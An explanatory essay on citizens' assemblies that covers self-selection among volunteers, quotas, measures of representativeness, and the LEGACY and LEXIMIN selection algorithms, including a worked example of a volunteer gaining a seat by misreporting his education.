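# How representative are citizens' assemblies? Self-selection, fair selection algorithms and online consultations on AI

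## How an assembly is drawn and what "representative" can mean

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, picked by lot, who study a question of public policy over several days or weekends. They hear experts, discuss the question with one another and recommend a course of action, usually to a government or parliament. Political scientists also use the wider term "mini-public", which includes smaller bodies such as citizens' juries. Choosing people for public tasks by lot is known as sortition. Ariel Procaccia, a Harvard computer scientist who works on selection methods, traces it in Scientific American's *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* to classical Athens, which filled most public offices by lot from among volunteers. In the best-known modern case, an Irish assembly of 99 people recommended in 2017 that the country allow abortion, and 66 percent of voters chose to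 repeal the constitutional ban in a referendum the next year.

Nobody votes for the members of an assembly, so its supporters rely heavily on the claim that the members are representative of the public. Organisers of online consultations on AI, some with about a thousand participants, make similar claims. "Representative" has at least four meanings in these debates, and a panel can be representative in one sense but fail badly in another.

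### The two-stage lottery

Political theorists who write about sortition mostly imagine an ideal version, in which organisers draw names from the whole population and everyone drawn agrees to serve. Real organisers cannot compel anyone, and most people decline. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, Nature, 2021) describes the usual practice, which has two stages. The organisers first invite thousands of people at random, and those who accept form the pool. A selection procedure, now often a computer program, then draws the panel at random from the pool, subject to quotas, which are lower and upper limits on how many panel members may have a given feature. On a panel of 40, for example, the organisers might require between 19 and 21 women.

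For Climate Assembly UK, which the House of Commons commissioned in 2019, the organisers wrote to 30,000 households. 1,727 people volunteered, and 110 of them got seats. The panel had to match the country on gender, age, region, education, ethnicity, urban or rural residence, and views on climate change. About 80 percent of the British population lives in urban areas, so 88 seats went to urban residents and 22 to rural ones.

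In Germany, municipalities keep the population registers. The organisers of a German assembly on nutrition wanted to send 20,000 invitations and involve no more than 80 municipalities, while still giving every resident of the country the same chance of being invited. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) addresses this problem. Other organisers deliberately give some residents a higher chance of an invitation. The political philosopher Annabelle Lever notes in The Conversation that Climate Assembly UK sent a fifth of its letters to people in the lowest-income postcodes.

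Some groups volunteer more readily than others, and a plain lottery among the volunteers would carry that skew, which researchers call self-selection, into the panel. *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) gives the example of an assembly on climate change in a country where 18 percent of people are "not very concerned" about it. If only 5 percent of the pool holds that view, a plain lottery for 100 seats will seat about five such people. A quota of 16 to 20 seats for people with that view prevents this underrepresentation.

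Organisers set quotas that limit each feature, such as gender or age, separately. Stratified sampling, which is common in surveys, instead divides the population into groups by combination of features and draws an exact number from each group. Two genders, four age bands, ten regions and three levels of education would make 240 groups, more than twice the number of seats in Climate Assembly UK. Quotas avoid this problem but leave the combinations of features largely uncontrolled.

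### Four meanings of "representative"

**Descriptive representation** is how closely the panel resembles the population on chosen features. Total variation distance measures this as half the sum of the absolute differences between the panel's share and the population's share in each category.

TVD = ½ × Σ |panel share − population share|

A panel that matches the population perfectly scores zero. A panel that is 60 percent women and 40 percent men, from a population split 50/50, scores ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10, which means that one member in ten would have to change category for the panel to match.

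The score depends on which categories one counts. Suppose a population divides evenly by sex and by age, with a quarter of the people in each combination. A panel of 20 young women and 20 old men would meet separate quotas for sex and age, scoring 0 on each, but it would score 0.50 on the two together. Lever makes a related objection that in a small assembly, matching the public on some features makes it impossible to match it on others, such as the proportion of women who are farmers rather than bank managers. This looks too strong as a general claim. *No Stratification Without Representation* (Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia, 2019) studies the idealised case in which everyone agrees to serve. As Flanigan and colleagues summarise the result, organisers can then fix the numbers for certain groups while only marginally reducing how well the panel represents others. This is not guaranteed when the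 panel is drawn from volunteers.

Lever also doubts that proportionality is the right target. People who are homeless or chronically ill may need more seats than their share of the population for other members to hear them at all. Giving them those extra seats would increase the panel's total variation distance from the population, so anyone who accepts her argument should not aim for a low distance.

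**Statistical representativeness** means that one can estimate population figures from the sample with a known margin of error. For a simple random sample of *n* people from a large population, in which a share *p* holds some view, the margin at 95 percent confidence is

1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

If 60 percent of the public favours a policy, the margin of error for support in a random panel is about 15 points with 40 members, 10 with 100 and 3 with 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, use a panel of 40 as their example because that is the median size in the OECD's database of mini-publics, where three-quarters of the panels have fewer than 78 members. Support in a random panel of 40 could easily be anywhere from 45 to 75 percent, and in about 7 percent of draws most members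 would oppose the policy. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who proposed such bodies decades ago, had in mind perhaps a thousand members.

The margin also describes the panel only before its members start talking. Spada and Peixoto call the panel's representativeness at that point "input representativeness". They contrast it with "output representativeness", the match between the panel's conclusions and those the whole population would reach after a similar process. Once members influence one another, their 40 opinions are no longer independent, and the formula above does not apply.

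**Equal chance** concerns the lottery itself. It is measured by selection probability, the chance that a given pool member ends up on the panel. These probabilities always add up to the number of seats, so with 110 seats and 1,727 volunteers the average is 6.4 percent whatever the method. Their spread depends on the method. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) describes the spread by the lowest and highest selection probabilities in the pool.

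**Authority to speak or act for others** has no comparable measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Representation* starts from Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book, which separates descriptive representation, or resemblance, from other things people mean by representation. These include authorisation, the process that gives representatives their position; accountability, the ability of the represented to punish a representative or get a response; and substantive representation, what the representative does on other people's behalf. Pitkin complained that the descriptive view left "no room for representation as accountability". A rural pensioner on a panel resembles other rural pensioners, but they did not choose her and cannot remove her.

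Later theorists offer accounts of representation that can apply to assemblies. Jane Mansbridge distinguishes accountability through the threat of punishment from accountability through giving reasons. An assembly can give its reasons in a report even though nobody can vote it out. Michael Saward holds that representation begins when someone claims to speak for others and an audience accepts or rejects the claim. Mark Warren calls the members of British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform "citizen representatives", lay people who represent other lay people. These accounts leave open how much power an assembly should have. Lafont (2017) argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* that letting mini-publics make binding decisions would make the political system as a whole less legitimate, though she defends other political uses for them.

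### Three panels

A panel can be representative in one of these four senses but not in another, as the examples below show. Each panel has 40 members, and for the random draw we assume that everyone selected serves.

| Panel | Resembles the public on the quota features | Has a known margin of error | Gives equal chances | Has authority to speak or act for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers hand-pick people to fit every quota | Yes | No | No | Only if someone confers it |
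| Pure random draw from the population, which misses several quotas | Not on the features it misses | Yes, about 15 points | Yes | Only if someone confers it |
| Draw from volunteers, which meets every quota | Yes | No | Usually not | Only if someone confers it |

The hand-picked panel could score as well on total variation distance as any other, but it lacks protection against the organisers' own preferences. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, cite the philosophers Oliver Dowlen and Peter Stone, who value lotteries because choosing randomly between equally acceptable options prevents the choice from being made for bad reasons. The concern is also practical. In 2017 and 2018, an employee recruited seven members of the Irish assembly through personal connections, and activists who opposed its recommendations then questioned whether it was biased.

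A random draw can look unrepresentative and still be statistically sound. In a population that is half female, a random panel of 40 will have between 19 and 21 women only about 36 percent of the time. With five more equally tight, independent quotas, roughly one draw in 430 would meet them all. Even for the 99 seats of the Irish assembly, Benadè and colleagues calculate that about 15 percent of purely random panels would have had 45 women or fewer. The margin of error describes how much panels vary across repeated random draws, so it already allows for such panels.

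Nobody knows each volunteer's chance of inclusion, because it depends on how willing that person was to say yes. The usual formula for the margin of error therefore can't be applied, however well the panel fits its quotas. A 2023 brief by Flanigan and colleagues describes when such a panel might still include about the right share of a group that wasn't measured. If 17 percent of the population has had its identity stolen, a purely random panel of 100 would include about 17 victims. A panel of volunteers might come close too, if victims volunteer at the same rate as other people of the same age, education and so on. That is plausible for an assembly on farming but much less so for one on online fraud, and meeting the quotas doesn't show whether it is true.

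### Why resemblance and equal chances conflict

The case for equal chances is mostly moral. The Norwegian sociologist Fredrik Engelstad, whose account of the benefits of sortition shaped later work, called this equality "the strongest normative argument in favour of sortition". Lyn Carson and Brian Martin's 1999 book stresses equality of opportunity. Stone argues that if all citizens have an equal claim to a good such as public office, and there are too few places, only a lottery with equal chances treats their claims justly.

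James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed the deliberative poll, also cares about equality, but his central argument depends on the panel resembling the public. He wants to learn what the whole public would think if it could consider the arguments and get its questions answered. A panel can show this only if it is a microcosm of the public, with people without degrees, for example, included in proportion to their share of the population.

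If everyone accepted the invitation, a large random draw would come close to serving both aims. The two aims conflict when groups accept at different rates. Suppose half the population are graduates, but eight of the ten people who volunteer are. If the panel has four seats and quotas reserve two for each group, each graduate has a 25 percent chance of serving, while both non-graduates are certain to serve. An equal lottery would give all ten people a 40 percent chance, but the panel would have, on average, 3.2 graduates and 0.8 non-graduates.

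The same arithmetic holds for any single feature. If a group must get seats in proportion to its share of the population, its members' average selection probability is

(seats ÷ pool size) × (group's share of population ÷ group's share of pool)

The chances can be equal across groups only if the second factor is 1 for every group, which means the pool already mirrors the public. Looser quotas narrow the gap. If each group in the example may have one to three seats, the organisers can always seat one non-graduate and three graduates, which makes the chances 50 and 37.5 percent. They cannot give both groups a 40 percent chance, because the panel must include at least one non-graduate and an equal lottery would seat fewer than one on average.

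How unfair this is depends partly on whether one counts only the volunteers or everyone who was invited. Suppose the ten volunteers came from letters to 100 graduates and 100 non-graduates. Eight percent of the graduates accepted and a quarter of those got seats, so 2 percent of the invited graduates reached the panel. Two percent of the non-graduates accepted and all of them got seats, so their share was also 2 percent. The lottery inside the pool favoured non-graduates exactly as much as the response to the letters favoured graduates. The average end-to-end probability, the chance of getting from the population to the panel, is therefore the same for both groups. But individuals have equal chances too only if one treats each person's answer to the letter as a matter of chance. In the Nature paper, Flanigan and colleagues choose not to rely on that assumption. They take the pool and the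 quotas as given, and they designed their algorithm, LEXIMIN, to make the chances inside the pool as equal as the quotas allow.

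## Who accepts the invitation, and what quotas can repair

A selection algorithm can choose only among volunteers and can balance only the features that the organisers asked about. Spada and Peixoto support mini-publics but want advocates to stop justifying them as representative. They count low acceptance of invitations among the hardest problems these bodies face. Their critique also covers small samples, members' influence on one another, and gaps in the lists from which organisers draw names.

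How much a small sample matters depends on the task. If 70 percent of the public favours a proposal, a random panel of 40 will contain a majority in favour about 99 times in 100. The same panel would be less reliable at naming the public's three most urgent issues, because an error of a few percentage points can change the list. Spada and Peixoto doubt that even 370 members, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points, would be enough for a complex assembly.

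Adding members would not remove the influence that members have on one another. A forceful speaker or a poor expert briefing can sway a large assembly as well as a small one, because everyone hears it. Spada and Peixoto therefore treat a whole assembly as a single observation of what the public would conclude after deliberating. To estimate that conclusion, organisers would have to run several assemblies in parallel and combine the results. This is feasible when members rank a fixed set of options, but much harder when each group writes its own proposals. Defenders such as Fishkin want the public's considered opinion, so they do not see it as a fault when members change their minds. That seems right, but a single assembly still cannot show how much the outcome would have differed in another assembly drawn in the same way.

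Invitation lists based on electoral registers can miss immigrants, homeless people and non-voters. Some countries have better sources. Switzerland's 2025 assembly on health costs drew names from the Federal Statistical Office's sampling frame, regardless of nationality.

### How many people accept

Spada and Peixoto found a median acceptance rate of 4 percent across 343 mini-publics in the OECD's database, and nine in ten had a rate below 11 percent. Some of those who accept do not attend. For Belgium's G1000, 3 percent of the people invited accepted, and 70 percent of those selected attended. The figures were 7 and 63 percent for British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform, and 8 and 52 percent for the Dutch Civic Forum.

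Some recent assemblies have had higher response rates. Citizens' Assembly 2025's *A reflection of the Swiss population that is as diverse as possible* reports that 2,004 of about 22,000 invited people registered, or 9 percent. Austria's Good Council, a privately organised assembly on wealth inequality in 2024, attracted about 14 percent of the 10,000 people invited. Most did not sign up even though the council paid members €1,200 per weekend, provided childcare and interpreters, and let them decide how to give away €25 million.

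These rates are not strictly comparable. Organisers of a 2017 British assembly on Brexit contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 expressed interest and 1,155 agreed to enter the pool, so the acceptance rate is either 55 or 23 percent, depending on which group one counts.

Kyle Redman, who designs and runs mini-publics, argues in Redman, Spada and Peixoto's *How representative is it really?* that better pay and a record of real influence would raise acceptance. He points to Ireland, where he puts the rate above 10 percent. Spada and Peixoto find this too optimistic. In the OECD data, the rate was 10 and 7.5 percent for two Irish assemblies and 3 percent for one in Belgium, which has also made assemblies a regular institution. Assemblies in Georgia and in Bologna reached 44 and 17.5 percent, although their countries had hardly any experience with assemblies.

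Self-selection also continues after the draw. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) compares dropout in 3 American and 22 Canadian assemblies. Dropout was disproportionately high among young people, indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education. A panel that met its quotas when selected may no longer meet them when it first sits.

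### How self-selection changes the pool

A low acceptance rate doesn't make a panel less representative if people decline for reasons unrelated to the topic. It does if people with certain opinions are more willing to serve. Suppose 40 percent of the public hold some view and accept invitations at a rate of 5 percent, while everyone else accepts at 3 percent. Of 10,000 letters, 4,000 go to people who hold the view and produce 200 volunteers, and the other 6,000 produce 180. People who hold the view now make up about 53 percent of the pool, so a plain lottery will on average give them a majority of the panel, even though they are a minority of the public. A larger panel would not correct this, because their share would only tend to be closer to 53 percent.

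The size of the distortion depends on the ratio of the two rates, so acceptance rates of 50 and 30 percent would produce the same pool. High acceptance helps because it limits how large that ratio can be. A deliberative poll on federalism in Japan, which Spada and Peixoto mention in their exchange with Redman, had an acceptance rate of 88 percent. At that rate, people who hold a view shared by 40 percent of the public can make up at most about 45 percent of the pool, even if they all accept. At 4 percent, they could in principle make up the entire pool or be absent from it.

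A quota on the view itself would bring the share of the panel who hold it back to 40 percent. Whether a quota on another trait would do the same depends on why people volunteered. Suppose half the public are graduates, and 60 percent of graduates but only 20 percent of non-graduates hold the view. If education alone determines who accepts, an education quota also brings the share back to 40 percent. But suppose the view drives acceptance instead, and in both groups 5 percent of people who hold it accept, compared with 3 percent of those who don't. Then 71 percent of graduate volunteers and 29 percent of non-graduate volunteers hold the view, so a panel split evenly by education would have about 50 percent who hold it. The quota removes only about 2 of the 13 percentage points by which the view is overrepresented among volunteers, although graduates are three times as likely as non-graduates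 to hold it.

### Traits the quotas leave out

Quotas correct much of the imbalance in the traits they cover. Lisbon did not stratify the selection of its assembly, and *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* finds that members more often had white-collar jobs and had more formal education, much like elected officials. In Switzerland, men, better-educated people and frequent voters were over-represented among those who registered. The final draw corrected the gender imbalance and largely corrected those in education and voting frequency, though people without post-compulsory schooling and people who rarely vote remained slightly under-represented.

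The Swiss organisers set quotas for voting frequency and political attitudes. Most organisers stratify only on a few sociodemographic traits, according to Paulis, Pilet and colleagues (2024) in *Fair Enough?*, who also note that members are often more interested in politics and more active than the public. Earlier research they cite found the same bias among potential members from less privileged groups. Even the Swiss quotas may not fully correct this bias, because a person who seldom votes but volunteers for several weekends of discussion about health costs may not be typical of people who seldom vote.

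*The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) compares members of the citizens' assembly of the same name with volunteers who were not chosen and with a survey of about 1,000 Austrian residents. The council closely matched the population across 35 sociodemographic and attitudinal categories. On an index from 0 to 1 of support for taxing wealth and inheritances, the public averaged 0.76 and the unselected volunteers 0.93. After adjusting for demographics and other recorded characteristics, the gap was still 0.11. The volunteers also scored 0.11 higher on an index of political activity, such as signing petitions and joining demonstrations.

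The members were about as politically active as the public, so the finding on engagement applies to the pool of volunteers. On taxation, however, the members scored 0.14 above the public after the council had ended, and serving on it had made no measurable difference to that score. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from who volunteered. The gap may be larger than usual because the council's founder was an heiress who campaigns on wealth inequality. Only 305 of the 1,374 volunteers who were not selected joined the study, which adds further self-selection.

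Personality can also skew a panel. Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, in *Representative Personalities?*, ran an experiment with 14,999 invitations to nine Austrian assemblies held in 2023 on the lessons of the pandemic. They measured locus of control, or how far people feel that their own actions, rather than luck or outside forces, determine what happens to them. Members averaged 3.95 on a five-point scale, against 3.50 in a reference survey of the population, a gap of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. No organiser sets a quota for this trait. Part of the gap could reflect age, since the survey targeted people up to 59 and the assemblies accepted people up to 89.

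The experiment tested whether changing the wording of the invitation letter could help. The standard version asked for people's ideas and solutions, another stressed their experiences, and a third, called "Voice", said that personal perspectives differ and that people who are seldom heard should be heard. The Voice letter raised acceptance by about 17 percent relative to the standard one. The members it recruited scored 0.13 to 0.18 points lower on locus of control, which closed between a quarter and two-fifths of the gap at almost no cost.

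### Which features people want represented

If quotas work mainly on the features they name, the choice of features matters a great deal. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the UK to find out which features those should be. Respondents saw pairs of invented assembly members and chose the one who would better represent them. Every profile listed gender, age group, ethnicity, disability, education, region and type of area. In the first survey, 1,151 people judged five pairs for a general assembly, where profiles also listed party affiliation, and five for a climate assembly, where they also listed concern about climate change. In the second, 576 people judged ten pairs for a climate assembly, with both party affiliation and climate concern listed. Each feature generally matched the respondent's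 own half the time, so the researchers could measure how much a mismatch lowered a profile's chance of being picked.

Party mattered most in the general assembly, and climate concern mattered most in the climate assembly when profiles did not show party. When profiles showed both, party came first and climate concern second, ahead of every demographic feature. Demographics still had some effect, especially among young respondents. In the general task, those aged 16 to 29 were about 21 percentage points less likely to pick a candidate from another age group. When asked what else would help, respondents to the second survey most often named deliberative qualities such as listening and openness, which no quota covers.

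These choices concern individual representatives, and someone who wants a representative from their own party may also want a panel that includes all parties. One respondent made this distinction about ethnicity, gender and disability. People were also told in the question to look for someone with a similar background, experiences and concerns, which encourages them to prefer someone who resembles them in some way.

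Kalayci and colleagues then tested whether organisers can leave out a quota on climate concern and rely instead on features correlated with it. They treated the 1,151 respondents as a pool and drew 250 panels of 40 under each of four rules, using LEXIMIN when a rule included quotas. The table gives the mean total variation distance between panel and pool on climate concern, and the number of members who would have to change category to eliminate that distance.

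| Quotas on | Mean distance | Members out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.094 | 3.8 |
| Seven demographic features | 0.095 | 3.8 |
| Demographics and party | 0.091 | 3.6 |
| Demographics, party and climate concern | 0.035 | 1.4 |

Fixing the party balance leaves most of the chance variation in climate concern in place because, on the published counts, party accounts for only about 11 percent of the variance in who is very concerned. In the pool, 69 percent of Green supporters were very concerned about climate change, against 15 percent of Reform UK supporters, but most respondents supported parties with more mixed views. Across panels of 20 to 80 people, with tighter and looser quotas, a direct quota on concern always reduced the error, while demographic and party quotas did so inconsistently.

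The simulation compared panels with the survey pool they were drawn from, not with the UK population, so there was no self-selection for the quotas to correct. The distance of 0.094 reflects chance variation in small samples. The experiment therefore shows that quotas on party and demographics give little protection against chance, but it does not directly test whether they correct a biased pool. The worked example above suggests that they would often do poorly at that too.

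Organisers can also set quotas for attitudes. The panel in *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) was recruited around Manchester using criteria for climate concern and political views. But no panel can have a quota for everything, so someone has to decide which opinions to include.

### The defences and the critics' replies

Redman argues that stratification, together with a high voting threshold, changes the calculation of how large a panel must be. Spada and Peixoto reply that stratification reliably reduces error only when organisers stratify by combinations of features, which most assemblies are too small to do. They see no clear gain in representativeness from the usual practice of balancing features separately. This claim is too strong for the features being balanced, as the last row of the table shows. Their argument that stratifying on observed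 traits does not correct for unobserved ones is stronger.

Redman's assemblies adopt a proposal only if at least 80 percent of members support it, a threshold that OECD and UN guides also recommend. This gives real protection against a skewed pool. If only half the public supported a proposal, supporters would have to be four times as likely to volunteer as opponents to make up 80 percent of the pool. With the 5-to-3 ratio used earlier, 80 percent support in the pool would correspond to about 71 percent support among the public.

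Spada and Peixoto object that a high threshold favours the status quo and may discourage members who hold minority views. Their strongest objection is that members vote after deliberating, and who is in the room affects what they hear. If the people who would have made the best case against a proposal never volunteered, the rest may approve it almost unanimously. The Good Council illustrates how agreement can form. After it ended, 87 percent of the members surveyed favoured a wealth tax with a €1 million allowance, a design that had featured on the council's website and repeatedly in its discussions. Volunteers who had not been selected were far more divided. The survey cannot show whether the wider public would have converged on the same design after six weekends.

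Many defenders compare citizens' assemblies with the alternatives. Parliaments differ markedly from the public in their social make-up, and open consultations tend to attract people with spare time and strong opinions. Redman concludes that mini-publics are "broadly representative – just not statistically representative", and more so than traditional forms of engagement. Spada and Peixoto agree that a typical mini-public is more diverse than a traditional consultation, but note that its organisers also spend far more on recruitment. The only study they know of that compared random invitations with an open call in otherwise similar processes found little difference in inclusiveness. Evidence from Lisbon suggests the same. Much of the advantage over elected bodies appears to come from the quotas and the recruitment effort, and less from the lottery alone.

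Other defenders say that good deliberation requires only that every important viewpoint be present, not that views be represented proportionally. This standard is much easier to meet. A random panel of 40 will miss a view held by 10 percent of the public only about 1.5 percent of the time. But self-selection weakens this defence too. If people who hold the view are a third as likely to volunteer as others, the chance of missing it rises to about 23 percent.

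Spada and Peixoto would rather have organisers focus on including groups known to have been left out. A Vancouver planning process had failed to recruit renters, so the organisers of a 2014 assembly in the city's Grandview-Woodland area designed their recruitment to bring renters in. They could justify the assembly's composition without claiming that it mirrored the whole city.

### Whether the public minds

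Paulis and colleagues gave survey respondents in Luxembourg information about who sat on the country's 2022 climate assembly. This had no general effect on respondents' willingness to accept the assembly's recommendations. But people who had been neutral or sceptical about mini-publics became more accepting when they learned that the assembly represented groups fairly, including their own, while unfair representation put off people who had been enthusiastic.

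Spada and Peixoto cite an experiment that found larger effects. In late 2022, 1,308 residents of Ireland read about a fictitious decision on a universal basic income, which always went against their own preference. In one version parliament decided alone, and in the others a mini-public advised it first. A mini-public that closely mirrored the population raised perceived fairness and willingness to accept the decision by about 0.6 standard deviations each. When graduates were over-represented by 5 percentage points, the gain in fairness fell by about half and the gain in acceptance by more than two-thirds. When people who disagreed with the respondent were over-represented by 5 points, both gains fell by roughly half, and at 20 points they disappeared. The experiment gave respondents exact figures for the imbalance, which few members of the public see for a real assembly.

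## How fair selection algorithms work

Many different panels can usually satisfy the same quotas, and the selection algorithm determines how likely each panel is to be chosen. Older algorithms aimed only to find a panel that met the quotas. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assembly members, used one of these older algorithms, which Flanigan and colleagues call LEGACY in their Nature paper.

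### LEGACY fills one seat at a time

Before each pick, LEGACY calculates how urgently the panel needs each feature:

need = (lower quota − members already chosen with the feature) ÷ (people left in the pool with the feature)

LEGACY takes the feature with the greatest need and picks at random among the people who have it. Once a feature reaches its upper quota, LEGACY removes everyone else with that feature from the pool. If it can no longer meet the quotas, it starts again.

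This usually finds a valid panel, but the method doesn't control anyone's chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented pool of 1,000 conservative men, 999 liberal women and one conservative woman. The panel has 200 seats and needs at least 99 women, 99 men, 99 liberals and 99 conservatives. Drawing 100 women and 100 men at random would meet these quotas and give everyone a 10 percent chance. But the pool has 999 liberals to 1,000 women, and 1,000 men to 1,001 conservatives. LEGACY therefore always ranks liberals or men as the greatest need, and its first 198 picks alternate between them. The conservative woman is neither, so her chance is at most 0.2 percent.

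### LEXIMIN designs a lottery over whole panels

LEXIMIN first works out how likely each panel should be and only then draws one. Listing every valid panel would take far too long, so it builds up a small set of them:

1. It finds a few panels that meet the quotas.
2. It calculates the fairest lottery over those panels, meaning the one that makes the lowest selection probability as high as possible.
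3. It gives each pool member a weight, which reflects how much the result would improve if that person's chance rose. It then searches all valid panels for the one with the highest total weight.
4. If that panel would improve the lottery, LEXIMIN adds it to the set and returns to step 2. If no panel would, the lottery is provably the best possible.
5. It fixes the chances of people who cannot do better and repeats the process for everyone else, raising the next-lowest chance. Once it has fixed everyone's chance, it draws a panel from the final lottery.

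The search in step 3 uses integer programming, a family of methods for finding the best set of yes-or-no choices under given limits. Here the choice is whether each person is on the panel, and the limits are the quotas. No known method solves every such problem quickly, but modern software handles those from real assemblies well. If no valid panel exists, LEGACY would keep restarting until the user gave up, whereas this software can detect the problem and suggest the smallest change to the quotas that would allow a valid panel.

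Suppose a panel of two must include one woman and one man, and one graduate and one non-graduate. The pool has three graduate women, three non-graduate men, one non-graduate woman and one graduate man. Any of the graduate women can be paired with any of the non-graduate men, which makes nine valid panels. The tenth consists of the non-graduate woman and the graduate man. If all ten panels are equally likely, each graduate woman and each non-graduate man has a 30 percent chance of being selected, while the other two people each have a 10 percent chance.

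LEXIMIN might start with a panel of one graduate woman and one non-graduate man. The other six people then have no chance of selection, so the search gives them all the weight and adds panels that include them. Eventually the set may hold three separate pairs of a graduate woman and a non-graduate man, plus the remaining pair. If a lottery gives each of these four panels a 25 percent chance, each of the eight people also has a 25 percent chance. No lottery can raise the lowest chance further, because two seats shared among eight people give an average chance of 25 percent.

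Step 5 matters when equal chances are impossible. In a five-person example from the Nature paper's supplement, a panel of three must include one older member, two younger ones and at least one person of each sex. The pool has two older and three younger people. Only one of the two older people can be selected, so LEXIMIN fixes their chances at 50 percent each, then raises the other three to 67 percent each. LEGACY, with one way of breaking ties, gives the older woman only a 33 percent chance.

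Anyone can run LEXIMIN on Panelot, a free website. In *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, Flanigan and Volić (2026) report that users drew 1,071 assemblies there on 294 days in 2024 and 2025. That total may well include trial runs, since the main databases have documented only "well over a thousand" mini-publics over several decades.

### The test on ten real pools

Flanigan and colleagues compared the two algorithms on ten pools that six organisations in Europe and North America had recruited for real assemblies. They ran LEGACY 10,000 times on each pool to estimate each person's chance of selection, whereas LEXIMIN calculates it exactly. The table shows three of the pools, labelled as in the paper.

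| Pool | Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| obf | 321 | 30 | 9.3% | at most 0.03% | 4.7% |
| sf(e) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| mass | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

In nine of the ten pools, LEGACY gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. The exception was "mass", where the quotas ruled out relatively few panels. Under LEXIMIN, the volunteer least likely to be selected had between 26 and 65 percent of the average chance, depending on the pool. In the median pool, 46 percent of volunteers had a lower chance under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN.

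The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, is zero when everyone has the same chance of being selected. LEXIMIN lowered it by 5 to 16 percentage points in the nine pools and hardly at all in "mass". The largest drop was in "obf", from 59 to 43 percent.

LEXIMIN did not noticeably improve how well panels represented combinations of features, such as being young and female. In sf(e), a national British panel, the two algorithms misrepresented largely the same two-feature groups by similar amounts, and a few groups were off by more than 15 percentage points. Organisers who care about a particular combination have to give it a quota or add it to the algorithm's objective.

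### Equal chances among volunteers or among citizens

Flanigan and colleagues show that differences in willingness to volunteer cannot explain the gaps they found in people's chances of selection under LEGACY. Lower chances in the pool can offset a greater willingness to volunteer, as in the earlier example of graduates, and leave end-to-end probabilities equal. But in the median pool, the average chance was more than 100 times the lowest. To offset that gap, the people with the lowest chance would have to volunteer more than 100 times as often as the average person, which is impossible at typical response rates of 2 to 5 percent.

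The defence works better for LEXIMIN, where the lowest chance any volunteer has of being selected is typically about half the average. Someone with that chance who was twice as likely as average to volunteer would have about an average chance overall. But LEXIMIN does nothing to ensure that a lower chance of selection is balanced by a higher chance of volunteering.

An earlier proposal aims directly at equal end-to-end probabilities. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, assume that each person accepts an invitation with some probability *q*. Their algorithm favours volunteers who were unlikely to accept, by making each volunteer's selection probability proportional to 1/*q*. If organisers invite *r* people out of a population of *n* to fill *k* seats, that selection probability is about *k*/(*rq*). The chances of being invited,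 accepting and then being selected multiply to

(*r*/*n*) × *q* × *k*/(*rq*) = *k*/*n*

The acceptance probability cancels out, so everyone has about the same chance of reaching the panel.

This requires an estimate of *q* for every volunteer, but organisers do not record the features of people who ignore the letter. For Climate Assembly UK, the researchers compared the pool with a general population survey and assumed that each feature affects acceptance independently. They simulated a population of 60 million in which their estimates were exactly right. In this simulation, their algorithm gave everyone close to an equal chance, while the Sortition Foundation's older method gave some people less than half of an equal chance and others 1.3 times an equal chance.

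The method also needs enough invitations to attract volunteers from every group. The researchers left climate concern out of their main analysis because only four volunteers were "not at all concerned", although that group's proportional share was 6.5 seats. Organisers also cannot set whatever quotas they want. On the Climate Assembly UK pool, the algorithm kept every group within five seats of its proportional share, a wider margin than organisers usually allow.

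The researchers add in the Nature paper that errors in the estimates could unfairly lower some people's chances of selection. The estimates also use only recorded features so, like quotas, the method cannot remove a skew in opinions among people who share those features.

*Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations*, a post on the blog Equality by Lot, also makes this its main criticism of the Nature paper, and dismisses quotas as "cosmetics" for this reason. That goes too far, since quotas do correct imbalances in the features they cover.

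The critic would abandon quotas, invite a simple random sample and count everyone who declines as an "absent member". If a third of the 150 people invited accepted, the assembly would have 50 present members and 100 visibly absent ones, and the organisers would publish the reasons people gave for declining. This would be honest, and it would push organisers to pay members properly and give them real influence. At the median acceptance rate of 4 percent, however, only six people would turn up.

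Another objection in the blog post is that most citizens cannot understand or check such a complicated algorithm, which gives officials and experts another opportunity to manipulate the result. Flanigan and colleagues had already tried a partial remedy at an assembly in Michigan. They converted LEXIMIN's lottery into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and the organisers drew the three digits live from lottery machines. A volunteer who appeared on 47 of the panels could see that their chance was 4.7 percent. In *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (2021), Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia later proved limits on how much this conversion can reduce fairness. With such a list, the public can check the draw and the chances, but most people still have to trust how the experts compiled it.

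### Gaining a seat by lying

Volunteers report their own features, and under LEXIMIN a well-chosen lie can greatly raise a volunteer's chance of selection. Take the same two-seat quotas as before, with a pool of three graduate women, four non-graduate men and four non-graduate women. Only a graduate woman and a non-graduate man can sit together, so each man has a 25 percent chance and the non-graduate women have none. If one man falsely claims to have a degree, he becomes the only possible partner for the four non-graduate women. LEXIMIN then gives each of these women a one in seven chance, the same as everyone else who told the truth. The liar has to sit on every panel that includes one of them, so his chance rises to four in seven, or 57 percent.

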